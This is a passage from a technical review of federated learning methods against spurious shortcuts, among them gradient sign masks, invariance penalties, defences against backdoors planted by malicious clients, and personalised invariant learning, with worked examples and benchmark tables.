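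Long local training can also weaken the comparison. The average gradient stays fixed while a client trains. Once the shared model has nearly converged, that average is close to zero, so the penalty is roughly the squared size of the client's own gradient. FedIIR then has the same weakness as Fed-IRM with many local steps.

### Which new clients the bound covers

Guo and colleagues prove a bound on the loss at the new clients described earlier, whose distributions are weighted sums of the participating clients' distributions. None of the weights $\lambda_c$ can be below $-\nu$. With $m$ participating clients, a label of 0 or 1 and a loss of at most $M$, the bound is

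$$R_\lambda(f) \le \bar R(f) + (1+m\nu)\,M\,\Big[\,I(\Phi,C) + \sup_{c,\,c'}\rho\big(P_c(X),P_{c'}(X)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two clients assign to the same set of inputs. The bound is tight only if the clients' best predictions agree and their inputs have similar distributions.

The second requirement makes the bound very loose. In the earlier example, weights of −7 and 8 described a new client where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. This means $\nu = 7$, so the multiplier is 15. Colour and shape agree on 70% of images at one client and 65% at the other, a distance of 0.05. A model that uses only shape has an error rate of 25% everywhere and no prediction disagreement, but the bound on its error rate is 0.25 + 15 × 0.05, or 100%.

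For hospitals, the bound can be uninformative even without negative weights. Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital system that almost any X-ray came from, so the distance between the two systems' inputs is close to 1. The bound is then roughly equal to the largest possible loss, or larger.

The bound does not apply to a client whose inputs contain something new, such as an unfamiliar scanner mark. It also does not cover the tests Guo and colleagues ran, because no weighted sum of photographs, paintings and cartoons produces a pencil sketch.

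### Tests on four image datasets

These tests used rotated digits, PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs. Each test held out one angle, style or collection and trained on the others. In the version with few clients, each client held one training environment, and all clients took part in every round. In the other version, 50 clients shared the same data, and only three or five took part in each round. The table gives average accuracy on the held-out environments.

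| Dataset | FedAvg, few clients | FedIIR, few clients | FedAvg, 50 clients | FedIIR, 50 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 94.5% | 95.0% | 90.8% | 93.0% |
| VLCS | 76.3% | 76.6% | 65.0% | 74.1% |
| PACS | 83.1% | 83.7% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| OfficeHome | 68.5% | 69.2% | 60.5% | 65.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 81.1% | 71.3% | 77.0% |

FedIIR's average gain is 0.5 points with few clients and 5.7 points with 50, but a difference in the amount of training may explain much of the larger gain. Every run lasted 100 rounds, with one pass over the local data per round. That amounts to 100 passes over all the data with three clients, but only about six with 50 clients, of which three take part in each round. The larger federations had no additional environments and no less data in total, so FedAvg's fall from 80.6% to 71.3% suggests that its training was unfinished. Guo and colleagues report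 that FedIIR learned faster, especially in the first 50 rounds. Its advantage may therefore come from speed rather than less reliance on unstable features, and longer runs would help separate the two explanations.

FedIIR's gain over FedAvg also varied with the style of the test images. With 50 clients on PACS, FedIIR scored 11.2 points higher on sketches but 2.1 points lower on photographs.

*Invariant Federated Learning for Edge Intelligence* later reported smaller advantages for FedIIR over FedAvg on two of the datasets. With 50 clients, the advantage was 4.4 points on VLCS, compared with 9.1 in the original tests, and 2.5 points on PACS, compared with 6.6. On rotated digits it was 3.4 points, slightly larger than before. With five clients on PACS, FedIIR was 0.1 points behind.

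None of the four datasets contains a planted shortcut, and a model can fail on sketches simply because it was not trained on any. The higher accuracy therefore does not show that FedIIR removed a spurious correlation.

With 50 clients, FedIIR beat FedAvg on VLCS, PACS and OfficeHome when the penalty weight $\gamma$ was 0.0001, 0.001 or 0.01, but did worse at 0.1. Guo and colleagues explain that a larger $\gamma$ requires smaller local steps. The penalty's gradient contains second derivatives of the loss, so it can become very large where the loss curves sharply.

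### Keeping only the updates that agree in sign

A simpler approach uses the sign of each gradient but not its size. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with two second-hand books of chess puzzles. In one book, a previous owner has drawn arrows showing the right moves, and in the other, someone has written out the solutions. A reader could solve every puzzle in both books by following the arrows and the notes, without learning chess. Averaging gradients allows a model to combine such shortcuts, because a rule that helps with only one book still contributes to the average.

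Their remedy, the AND-mask, checks each parameter separately. If $g_{e,j}$ is the gradient of parameter $j$ in environment $e$, and there are $d$ environments, the mask is

$$m_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \big|\sum_e \mathrm{sign}(g_{e,j})\big| \ge \tau d \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The algorithm multiplies the average gradient by this mask. Setting $\tau = 0$ gives ordinary averaging, and with $\tau = 1$ a parameter changes only if its gradient has the same sign in every environment.

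Parascandolo and colleagues tested the AND-mask on artificial data in which the stable pattern was a complicated set of interlocking spirals and the shortcuts were simple but differed between environments. A straight line through the shortcut features classified all the pooled data perfectly. Of the methods they tried, which included IRM, only the AND-mask reached perfect accuracy on new data. They also gave random labels to 25% of the images in a standard photograph collection and treated each image as its own environment. An ordinary network memorised the wrong labels, while one trained with the mask mostly predicted the correct labels for those images.

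*Gradient Masked Federated Optimization* (2021) brought the AND-mask to federated learning. In that version, the server still averaged the clients' models as usual and then took an extra step along the masked gradient, so a shortcut could still enter through the ordinary average. Tenison, Sreeramadas and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Masked Averaging for Federated Learning*, instead apply a mask to the averaged update itself. They found that a hard mask slowed training, so they use a soft one. If $\Delta_{n,j}$ is the change that client $n$ makes to parameter $j$ during local training, the agreement score over $N$ clients is

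$$A_j = \Big|\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathrm{sign}(\Delta_{n,j})\Big|$$

The server keeps the whole average if $A_j$ is at least $\tau$, and otherwise multiplies it by $A_j$.

Suppose five clients of equal size each take one gradient step from zero. As before, a feature that agrees with the label at rate $a$ gains weight in proportion to $a - \frac{1}{2}$. The table uses $\tau = 0.6$ and gives weight changes in units of the step size.

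| Feature | Agreement with the label at the five clients | Plain average | Sign agreement | Hard mask | Soft mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% at all five | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Colour | 90%, 90%, 90%, 40%, 40% | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Background | 90%, 80%, 90%, 80%, 85% | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Both masks suppress colour because its gradient points in different directions at different clients. They don't affect the background, because its gradient points the same way at every client even though its reliability varies.

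More training does not solve this. In the original two-client example, where colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time, both clients raise the weight on colour until it reaches about 1.39, the best value for the second client. Beyond that point their gradients for this weight have opposite signs, so a hard mask that requires unanimity stops it from growing. The weight on shape stops at about 1.10, so the model still follows colour whenever colour and shape disagree. Requiring unanimity limits a shortcut to the best weight for the client where it is least predictive, but does not remove it.

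Another limitation of the soft mask is that, as long as $A_j$ is above zero, it changes the size of an update but not its direction. Training therefore stops only where the average update is zero, just as in FedAvg. A logistic regression has a single minimum, so with small steps and enough training, it would end up with the same weights as without the mask. In a neural network, slowing some updates can lead to a different minimum, but the resulting model won't necessarily use fewer shortcuts.

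Tenison and colleagues tested planted shortcuts by colouring handwritten digits so that each client had its own relation between colour and digit, and the test data had a relation no client had. The mask improved on FedAvg by 1.0 to 2.7 points in six settings. But FedAvg already scored 84% to 90%, compared with about 12% on the two-colour digits of earlier experiments. The clients' colour rules conflicted, so averaging probably cancelled most of the shortcut before the mask had any effect. On digits from real writers, the mask raised FedAvg's accuracy from 94.3% to 95.6% when 30 clients took part in each round, but lowered it from 96.2% to 95.6% when ten did.

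### Dead zones

A strict mask can also stop useful learning. Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021) point out in *SAND-mask* that gradient signs across $n$ environments can form $2^n$ patterns, only two of which are unanimous. If every pattern were equally likely, the mask would block a parameter's update half the time with two environments, 94% of the time with five and 99.8% of the time with ten. They use the term "dead zone" for a region where the mask blocks updates.

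On the spiral data, the AND-mask relied heavily on momentum, an optimiser setting that keeps parameters moving in the direction of earlier updates. With little momentum, the network often failed to learn the spirals. Plain FedAvg has no momentum at the server, so a blocked parameter would stay where it was until the signs changed.

The mask is also sensitive to noise, because a tiny gradient counts as much as a large one. A client with no useful information about a feature still counts toward the agreement, and a few unusual images can determine the sign of its gradient. Shahtalebi and colleagues propose a smoother mask that also depends on whether the gradients have similar sizes. The soft mask of Tenison and colleagues avoids most dead zones, but it still blocks the update completely when ten clients split five to five.

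### FedIPG: separating invariant and client-specific directions

*Invariant Federated Learning for Edge Intelligence* proposes a penalty, FedIPG, that each client can compute without any information about the others. It assumes that client $i$'s best parameters are the sum of an invariant part $w^I$, which all clients share, and a client-specific part $w^e_i$ at right angles to it. The negative gradient points roughly from the current parameters towards the client's best ones. At $w = w^I$ it therefore points along $w^e_i$, at right angles to $w$. FedIPG penalises any departure from this:

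$$f_i(w) = R_i(w) + \lambda\,\big(\nabla R_i(w)\cdot w\big)^2$$

Suppose a model has a weight for shape and a weight for colour, and the best values are (1, 1) at one client and (1, 2) at the other. If the losses are equally curved in every direction, averaging gives (1, 1.5), which uses colour. At (1, 0), which ignores colour, the directions to the two clients' best values are (0, 1) and (0, 2). Both are at right angles to (1, 0), so the penalty is zero. The only other point with zero penalty at both clients is (0, 0), where the model ignores its inputs. Unlike sign agreement, the penalty can therefore detect a shortcut whose best weight has the same sign at both clients.

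FedIPG's penalty is closely related to IRMv1's. The product $\nabla R_i(w)\cdot w$ measures how the loss would change if all the parameters grew by the same proportion. In a linear model, this is the same as scaling the output, so the two penalties are identical. In a network with $L$ layers, standard ReLU units and no intercepts, FedIPG's penalty is $L^2$ times IRMv1's.

FedIPG therefore shares the main weakness of Fed-IRM, and its paper proves that adding the penalty does not change which model is best for a client. The published algorithm avoids the problem by taking one gradient step per round.

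FedIPG did slightly better than FedIIR on every dataset in the same tests where FedIIR's advantage shrank. With 50 clients, FedIPG scored 95.7% on rotated digits, 69.3% on PACS and 75.3% on VLCS, 0.8 to 1.5 points higher than FedIIR. It also needs one exchange per round, while FedIIR needs two.

Tests on coloured digits are more relevant to shortcuts. In one, 50 clients trained on nine of ten combinations of colours and digits, and the model was tested on the tenth. Over ten such tests, FedIPG's average accuracy was about 5% better than FedAvg's and 2% better than FedIIR's. FedIPG was the most accurate of the three methods in five of the ten tests. In another set of tests, with a simpler network, FedIPG scored 64.0% when the digits were coloured, 62.8% when the background was coloured and 62.1% when both were. FedAvg scored 45.7%, 49.7% and 52.8%, and central ERM scored 55.8%, 52.8% and 66.5%.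 The number of clients and images varied between these three tests to meet a target accuracy of 60%, so the scores do not show which kind of colouring was hardest.

### Shortcuts planted by malicious clients

Some clients may create a shortcut on purpose. In a backdoor attack, they train the shared model to give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a particular trigger, while leaving its other answers unchanged. A backdoor in a phishing filter, for instance, could let through malicious emails that contain the trigger. The trigger's relation to the label exists at only a few clients, so a rule that requires broad agreement should suppress the shortcut.

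*Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* (Wang, Koyejo and colleagues, 2022) explains why simpler defences fail. The backdoor trigger rarely appears in honest clients' data, so those clients' losses hardly depend on the parameters that respond to it. Their gradients for those parameters are small and noisy, and a few malicious clients can easily outweigh them. The malicious updates may otherwise look normal, so a defence that compares whole updates can miss them.

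Their defence combines the AND-mask with a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Suppose two of ten clients are malicious. For a parameter that responds to the trigger, four honest clients send +0.01, four send −0.01 and the two malicious clients send +1. The plain average is 0.20. Trimming two values from each end reduces it to 0.003, but the parameter still moves in the malicious clients' direction. The signs split six to four, so the average sign is 0.2, and a mask with $\tau = 0.6$ blocks the update.

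Trimming is necessary when most of the signs agree. If all eight honest clients send +0.1 and the two malicious clients send −5, the honest majority is large enough for the parameter to pass the mask, but the plain average is −0.92, while the trimmed mean is +0.1. Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, combining the mask with trimming is less likely than trimming alone to move a parameter towards the malicious clients' target.

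The experiments tested the defence with 100 clients on small photographs, the sentiment of tweets and phishing emails. Malicious clients made up 10% of the federation for tweets and 20% for the other tasks. Attack success measures how often the model gave the attacker's chosen label to inputs containing the trigger.

| Method | Photographs: accuracy / attack success | Tweets: accuracy / attack success | Phishing: accuracy / attack success |
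|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 67.9% / 71.7% | 72.2% / 44.0% | 99.9% / 99.9% |
| Trimmed mean alone | 68.7% / 51.2% | 72.8% / 64.0% | 99.9% / 99.9% |
| Mask and trimmed mean | 67.7% / 0.1% | 68.7% / 29.6% | 99.9% / 0% |
| FedAvg without an attack | 71.8% / 0% | 73.1% / 9.5% | 99.9% / 0% |

The defence almost eliminated the backdoor in two tasks. It was less effective on tweets, where it also reduced ordinary accuracy by 3.5 points compared with FedAvg. Wang and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends on whole sentences, so clients share fewer stable features in tweets than in pictures of objects.

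### The cost to an honest minority

The mask cannot distinguish a malicious minority from an honest one. Suppose the two clients that sent +1 in the example are hospitals that treat a rare disease, and the parameter responds to a real sign of that disease. The other eight hospitals have no such patients, so their gradients are small and noisy. The server receives the same ten numbers as before and blocks the update.

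The theory of Wang and colleagues does not cover this case. It assumes that the honest clients' best models are fairly close together and that the malicious clients' target lies outside the range those models span. Its analysis of a single parameter also assumes that all honest clients would move it in the same direction. They report accuracy over all ordinary test data, which could hide a large loss at a few unusual clients. The lower accuracy on tweets is consistent with such a loss but does not show which clients it affected.

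*Invariant Federated Learning for Edge Intelligence* recommends that clients with very unusual data leave before training starts. In one test, 20 clients held rotated digits, and including a client whose digits had very different angles lowered the model's accuracy by up to 20%. But the test measured accuracy on the training data, so it could not show whether including that client would improve accuracy for new clients.

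An unusual client may be the only one that reveals a shortcut. Suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time at nine hospitals and 10% at a tenth. The gradient signs split nine to one, so the update passes a mask with $\tau = 0.6$. The plain average would raise the weight on colour by 0.32. Trimming two values from each end, a defence against backdoors, would strengthen the shortcut further by discarding the tenth hospital's update and raising the weight by 0.40 instead. Requiring unanimity would let the tenth hospital block the update, but would give every noisy or malicious client the same power. V-REx would give the tenth hospital more weight once its loss rose above the average, but a malicious client could also gain influence by reporting a high loss.

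## Models adapted to each client

A shared model may not suit every client, because some features predict the label only at certain clients. A client can make a personalised model by fine-tuning the shared one, which means training it further on local data alone. But useful local features and shortcuts both vary between clients, so it is hard to keep the useful features without the shortcuts.

Suppose a hospital in a mining town diagnoses a lung disease from X-rays. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time at every hospital. A pattern of small nodules, common in miners, agrees with the label 85% of the time at this hospital but is uninformative elsewhere. The tint that the hospital's scanner gives its images also agrees with the label 85% of the time, but a new scanner will reduce this to 10%. The errors of the three features are independent.

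| Features the model uses | Accuracy, old scanner | Accuracy, new scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% |
| Shape, nodules and tint | 91% | 67% |
| Shape and nodules | 85% | 85% |

Requiring features to be invariant across all hospitals removes both the nodules and the tint, which gives the model in the first row. Fine-tuning that model at the mining hospital restores both, which gives the model in the second row, but the hospital wants the model in the third.

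### How quickly fine-tuning restores a shortcut

Wang and colleagues considered personalisation for people who train a model on their phones in one place and then travel. They coloured handwritten digits in opposite ways in two environments, so that red, for example, went with the digit 0 in one and the digit 1 in the other. Each client trained in one environment, chosen at random. The links between colour and digit cancelled out in the combined data, so the shared model relied little on colour.

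The clients then fine-tuned the shared model. Within a few batches, accuracy in a client's own environment had become clearly higher than accuracy in the other one. Stopping early would limit this gap, but a client with data from only one environment cannot measure it and so has no basis for choosing when to stop.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test on coloured objects, on faces where hair colour correlated with gender, and on photographs of actions where the background correlated with the action. Each cell in the table gives accuracy in the worse environment, followed by the gap between environments in percentage points.

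| Method | Digits | Objects | Faces | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 84.7% / 0.5 | 88.8% / 0.1 | 90.6% / 0.2 | 72.0% / 0.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 70.4% / 28.5 | 80.4% / 15.6 | 84.9% / 11.4 | 62.0% / 18.0 |
| Ditto | 72.4% / 25.8 | 95.2% / 3.1 | 88.4% / 8.2 | 64.4% / 15.1 |
| Wang and colleagues' remedy | 87.0% / 8.1 | 96.3% / 2.3 | 92.5% / 0.2 | 73.0% / 3.1 |

Ditto, an earlier method, penalises the distance between the personalised model's parameters and the shared model's. The gap averaged 18.38 points across the four datasets with plain fine-tuning and 3.42 with the remedy.

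### Keeping the shared model's weaknesses

The remedy uses adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes calculated to make a model fail. A client computes these changes from the shared model, which relies mostly on shape, so the changes mostly disturb shape. A personalised model that still relies on shape should fail on the same images, while one that has switched to colour can still classify them correctly. Wang and colleagues found that, during fine-tuning, the share of adversarial examples that also fooled the personalised model fell as the accuracy gap grew.

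They therefore penalise the personalised model when its predictions on these altered images differ from the shared model's. Suppose the shared model's output is 1.10 times shape, and a fine-tuned model's output is 0.55 times shape plus 0.55 times colour, with each feature coded as +1 or −1. The two models give identical outputs when shape and colour agree, so ordinary images would show little difference between them at a client where the features nearly always agree. If an adversarial change moves shape from +1 to −0.5 and leaves colour at +1, the shared model outputs −0.55 and the fine-tuned one 0.28, and the penalty applies to this difference. In their experiments, matching predictions on unaltered images did not stop the gap from widening.

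Simply adding the altered images to the training data with wrong labels did not work either, and the gap on digits still doubled from 6 to 12 points. An analysis of logistic regression suggests why. How well the attacks transfer depends on the angle between the two models' weight vectors, but reliance on the shortcut also depends on the size of the weights. Enlarging all of a model's weights can increase its reliance on colour without changing the angle. The full remedy therefore also penalises the distance between the two models' parameters, as Ditto does, and neither penalty was enough by itself.

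Some of the advantage over Ditto may come from how Wang and colleagues chose the settings. They selected their own models by local validation accuracy minus any loss in attack transfer, and the competing models by local validation accuracy alone. Selecting by accuracy alone favours a weak penalty, because relying on the shortcut raises local accuracy.

Averaged over both environments, the remedy was 4.48 points more accurate than the shared model, while plain fine-tuning was slightly less accurate than the shared model on all four datasets. Further training on the stable features could explain the remedy's gain. The gain does not show that the remedy keeps useful local features, since the theory assumes that clients differ only in the shortcut.

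The remedy also depends on the shared model not relying on the shortcut. If colour agreed with the label at every client, the shared model would rely on colour, the adversarial changes would target it, and the penalty would keep each personalised model relying on it too.

### Personalised invariance

Tang, Guo and Zhang (2022), in *Exploiting Personalized Invariance for Better Out-of-distribution Generalization in Federated Learning*, proposed keeping any feature that is stable across one client's own environments, even if other clients lack it. In the mining example, nodules qualify and tint does not. Their method, PerInvFL, trains client *k*'s parameters $\theta_k$ by minimising

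$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_k} L^{\text{IRMv1}}_e(\theta_k) + \beta\,\|\theta_k-\nu\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{E}_k$ contains the client's environments, $L^{\text{IRMv1}}_e$ is the loss plus the IRMv1 penalty in environment $e$, and $\nu$ is a shared model that the clients train with IRMv1, treating each client as an environment. The local penalty is supposed to reject shortcuts, while the pull towards $\nu$ compensates for scarce local data.

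The theory guarantees the best personalised predictor only if each client alone has about as many environments as Arjovsky and colleagues required for IRM. With fewer environments, it still guarantees invariance but not the best accuracy.

The experiments gave each of four clients a single environment. Colour agreed with the label for 80% to 95% of the digits in training and 10% in the test, and each client's digits had their own rotation. The shared IRM model scored 51.5%, and fine-tuning reduced this to 21.4%. Fine-tuning with only the pull towards the shared model scored 31.2%, and PerInvFL scored 53.5%. The local penalty therefore had an effect even with one environment, probably because the pull keeps the client away from its own optimum, where the penalty would be zero. But guessing gives 50% on this task, so the digits provide little evidence that PerInvFL learned useful local features.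 On the waterbird images, where each client had its own species, PerInvFL scored 71.2% and the shared IRM model scored 62.8% when 10% of birds were on their usual background.

### FedSDR: finding the shortcuts first

FedSDR, by Tang and colleagues, looks for shortcuts jointly across clients and then trains each client's model to avoid them. It is based on a causal graph with separate variables for the client and the environment. The client influences the personalised invariant features, such as nodules. The environment and the label influence the shortcut, such as tint. Other invariant features are common to all clients.

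The graph implies two conditional independences:

- **Shortcut and client.** Among images with the same label and environment, the shortcut is independent of the client. Patients with the same diagnosis and the same type of scanner have the same distribution of tints at every hospital, so hospitals can learn about tint together.
- **Shortcut and invariant features.** Among images with the same label, the shortcut is independent of both the shared and the personalised invariant features. Among sick patients, tint reveals nothing about nodules.

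The clients begin by training a shortcut extractor $\Psi$, a network whose features should predict the label differently in different environments. With $N$ clients, the objective is

$$\min_{\Psi,\,w}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\Big[R_k(w\circ\Psi)-\lambda\,D_k(\Psi)\Big]$$

$$D_k(\Psi)=\mathbb{E}_k\Big[\tfrac12\sum_{e,\,e'}\big\|w_e(\Psi(X))-w_{e'}(\Psi(X))\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $w_e$ is the best classifier for environment $e$ that uses only the features in $\Psi$. The loss $R_k$ excludes features that carry no information about the label, and $D_k$ rewards disagreement between environments, whereas IRM would penalise it. In the original colour example, the best outputs from colour are ±2.20 in one environment and ±1.39 in the other, so $D_k$ is 0.66 for colour. It is zero for shape. A cap on the reward stops the disagreement from dominating the loss.

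In each round, the server sends out $\Psi$ and one classifier per environment. Clients update $\Psi$ and the classifiers for the environments they have data from, and the server averages the results. A client with data from only one environment can use classifiers that other clients trained in other environments.

Each client also trains its own model, with features $\Phi_k$ and classifier $w_k$, while avoiding what the extractor has found:

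$$\min_{\Phi_k,\,w_k}\ R_k(w_k\circ\Phi_k)+\gamma\,I(\Phi_k;\Psi\mid Y)$$

The last term is conditional mutual information, the amount that the model's features reveal about the shortcut once the label is known. It is hard to compute, so Tang and colleagues borrow a simpler measure from Jiang and Veitch:

$$\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_k\big[\Phi_k(X)\,\big(\Psi(X)-\mathbb{E}_k[\Psi(X)\mid Y]\big)\big]\Big\|_1$$

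This is the average covariance between the two sets of features within each label. In the mining example, suppose the extractor outputs the tint as +1 or −1. The measure is then 0.51 if the model also uses tint and zero if it uses nodules. Covariance can miss nonlinear relations. It is also zero if tint agrees with the label for every image at a client, because tint then does not vary among patients with the same diagnosis. The penalty can therefore work only at clients that have some exceptions to the shortcut.

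### What FedSDR takes for granted

The proof that the extractor finds every shortcut and nothing else requires balanced labels, inputs that mix the underlying features linearly, and more environments than shortcut dimensions.

The proof also assumes that the invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment. If each client has one environment, this requires clients in different environments to have similar personalised features on average. If only the mining hospital had the old scanner, nodules would also seem to vary with the scanner.

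The distinction between environments and clients matters for the same reason. If every hospital were its own environment, $D_k$ would reward nodules as much as tint, and the penalty would remove both. FedSDR avoids this only because someone has labelled environments across hospitals, for instance by scanner model.

In an experiment that closely met the assumptions, Tang and colleagues generated data with three shared dimensions, three personalised ones and six shortcut dimensions. They used 100 clients, ten training environments and 5,000 test environments. FedSDR's accuracy was 96.1% on average and 92.5% in the worst environment. FedIIR, which is designed to find features invariant across all clients, scored 70.8% and 67.4%. Classifiers that used only the true invariant features, including the personalised ones, scored about 97.5% in every environment. FedPAC, a personalised method with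 no defence against shortcuts, scored 98.8% on average but 9.0% in the worst environment.

### FedPIN: using shared features as an anchor

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Causally Motivated Personalized Federated Invariant Learning with Shortcut-Averse Information-Theoretic Regularization*, tried to do without environment labels and linear mixing. In their causal graph, the shared invariant features influence the personalised ones. So among patients with the same diagnosis, personalised features should vary with the shared features but shortcuts should not, which gives a way to tell the two apart. For example, their method, FedPIN, might learn that sick miners with larger cloudy patches also have more nodules, but not a different tint.

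In FedPIN, the clients first learn the shared features together. Two classifiers predict the label from these features, and one also receives the client's identity as input. FedPIN penalises the difference between their losses, since identity should not improve the prediction if the features are invariant. In the original colour example, adding identity reduces the loss by 0.010 when predicting from colour and by zero when predicting from shape.

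This comparison can detect an unstable feature only if the feature's relation to the label differs between clients. The derivation, however, assumes that environment and client are independent. Under that assumption, two hospitals would have the same mixture of scanners, and the comparison would show no difference between them. In the experiments, each client had one environment, so the client's identity revealed the environment.

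With the shared features $\Phi_g$ in hand, each client minimises

$$R_k(w_k\circ\Phi_k)-\lambda\,I(\Phi_k;\Phi_g\mid Y)+\gamma\,H(\Phi_k)$$

The information term rewards features related to the anchor among examples with the same label. The entropy term penalizes any extra content, so adding a shortcut increases the penalty without increasing the reward. In practice, FedPIN pulls a client's features for an image towards the shared features for that image and pushes them away from the features of an ordinary model trained on the client's data. It uses variance in place of entropy.

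The anchor fails if a shortcut is related to how severe the disease is. If a hospital keeps a portable X-ray machine for its sickest patients, traces of that machine will appear with larger cloudy patches even among patients who all have pneumonia, so the traces will resemble a personalised feature. Conversely, if nodules were unrelated to the shared features once the diagnosis was known, FedPIN would have no basis for favouring nodules over tint.

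### Results on digits, clothing, birds and drawings

Both methods were tested in the same way. On coloured digits and clothing, colour agreed with the label 90% of the time at some clients and 80% at others. On the bird images, 95% of birds had their usual background at some clients and 85% at others. Each client had one environment and its own selection of digits, items or species. Agreement in the test environments ranged from 0% to 100%. For PACS, the test images came from a style absent from training. The table gives accuracy in the worst test environment, followed by the average.

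| Method | Digits | Clothing | PACS | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 3.4% / 51.0% | 0.2% / 50.0% | 41.7% / 47.7% | 54.1% / 68.0% |
| Federated IRM | 46.4% / 49.1% | 47.8% / 49.4% | 46.4% / 50.8% | 60.4% / 68.6% |
| Federated IRM, then fine-tuning | 14.3% / 54.3% | 11.1% / 53.5% | 43.2% / 50.0% | 60.3% / 69.5% |
| FedSDR | 53.9% / 55.6% | 56.9% / 61.9% | 52.1% / 56.2% | 65.3% / 73.2% |
| FedPIN | 53.6% / 55.4% | 59.8% / 63.1% | 55.4% / 58.6% | 73.8% / 75.8% |

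Fine-tuning after IRM brought back the colour shortcut but barely changed the worst-case result on birds. The dilemma is therefore most serious when the shortcut is easy to learn, as colour is.

FedSDR and FedPIN clearly stopped the models from relying on colour, but on digits both were only slightly better than guessing. The models can hardly have learned much about shape, let alone features specific to each client. The bird results are stronger evidence, especially for FedPIN. Its shared model scored 63.4% in the worst environment, and personalisation raised this to 73.8%, or to 64.0% without the anchor term.

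The settings for FedSDR and its competitors were chosen using a validation environment where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. A real client would not have such data, which matters because FedSDR is sensitive to the setting $\gamma$. On birds, its worst-case accuracy was 65.3% at $\gamma = 1.4$, 57.6% at 1.0 and 48.3% at 10. On digits, the best value was 10,000, and accuracy fell to 1.8% at 1,000.

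The extractor's reward for disagreement mattered much less. With $\lambda = 0$, the extractor is an ordinary ERM model, and FedSDR still scored 61.9% on birds. Much of FedSDR's benefit on this dataset may therefore come from avoiding whatever ERM learns first. This works when ERM learns the shortcut, but FedSDR would discard a stable feature if ERM learned that instead, as happened with EIIL.

Tang (2025) acknowledges in *Causally Motivated Collaborative Learning Across Heterogeneous Data Distributions* that nobody has measured how well either causal graph matches clients' real data. In the thesis's tests on the bird images with 80 clients, FedAvg took 473 seconds to run, FedSDR 1,565 and FedPIN 1,733.

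### Local accuracy and accuracy elsewhere

Personalised methods usually report accuracy on each client's own kind of data. In *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Hussaini, Theiß and Stein (2025) also measured accuracy on the pooled test data of all clients, which they call out-of-distribution. In their most extreme test, each of 100 clients had examples of only two of the ten handwritten digits.

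| Model | Client's own test data | All clients' test data |
|---|---|---|
| Shared FedAvg model | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| The same model after five local passes | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Client training alone | 99.1% | 19.6% |
| Mixed model before local training | 98.8% | 88.1% |

The mixed model comes from FLIU, a variant of FedAvg that Hussaini and colleagues propose. After each round, the client averages its own parameters with the shared ones, here giving its own a weight of 25%. The mixed model did better than the shared FedAvg model on both measures, but further local training reduced its accuracy on the pooled data to 43.5%. To keep the benefit, a client would have to use the mixed model without training it further.

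Local training did not always help even the client that did it. When the clients' mixes of digits differed less sharply, it slightly lowered both local and pooled accuracy. On small photographs with a similar split, it raised local accuracy from 62.3% to 64.9% but lowered pooled accuracy from 62.3% to 49.6%.

These tests contained no planted shortcuts. A client that has only 3s and 7s can improve its local accuracy by never predicting any other digit, which is sensible if it will never encounter one. The drop in pooled accuracy matters for a client whose mix of labels may change, but it does not show that the model has switched to an unstable feature. A test for shortcuts would keep the client's digits the same and change only a feature such as their colour, as the tests of FedSDR did.

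### A client with a single environment

A client with data from one environment cannot tell useful local features from shortcuts using those data alone. In the mining hospital's images, nodules and tint each agree with the label 85% of the time, with independent errors, so swapping the two leaves the statistics unchanged. Even with more images from the same scanner, the data would look the same if tint were the stable feature and nodules were about to become unreliable. Any algorithm must therefore treat both cases alike, so in at least one of them it either gives up a useful feature or relies on an unstable one.

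Lin and colleagues made the same kind of argument about pooled data without environment labels. In practice the outcome is usually worse than a coin toss, because shortcuts are often easier to learn. *FuseFL* (2024) describes clients that train in isolation as prone to predicting from spurious features. This problem motivates its method, which combines separately trained models.

Exceptions within the client's data do not show which feature is the shortcut either, because tint and nodules are both imperfect predictors. Knowing which feature to suspect does help. On coloured digits, Wang and colleagues sampled equally often from images that followed the colour scheme and images that broke it, which cut the gap between environments from 28.5 to 14.5 points. A method that used a fine-tuned model's mistakes to guess the exceptions reduced the gap only to 27.8 points.

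FedSDR and FedPIN can work with one environment per client because other clients supply the missing comparison. Comparing hospitals can show that tint is unreliable if some of them use different scanners and the federation records which. But it cannot expose a shortcut that exists only at the mining hospital, such as a local habit of marking the X-rays of patients with suspected disease, because the marks and the nodules are then both features that predict the label at one hospital.

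The hospital would have to find out for itself, for example by labelling some images taken under changed conditions. Twenty images would usually be enough to detect a fall in a feature's agreement with the label from 85% to 10%, but not to reliably detect a fall to 75%, because chance alone typically moves the observed rate by about 8 points.

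## What independent comparisons show

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own methods with datasets, networks and settings they chose themselves. In benchmarks that give every method the same data and the same number of tuning attempts, invariance penalties have mostly failed to beat ERM, although there are exceptions.

### DomainBed and WILDS

For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a testbed for centralised training with seven image datasets and nine methods. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and test environment, repeated the whole study three times, and trained 45,900 networks in all. When they chose settings by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0%, and the best method, CORAL, 67.2%. CORAL penalises differences between environments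 in the means and covariances of the features.

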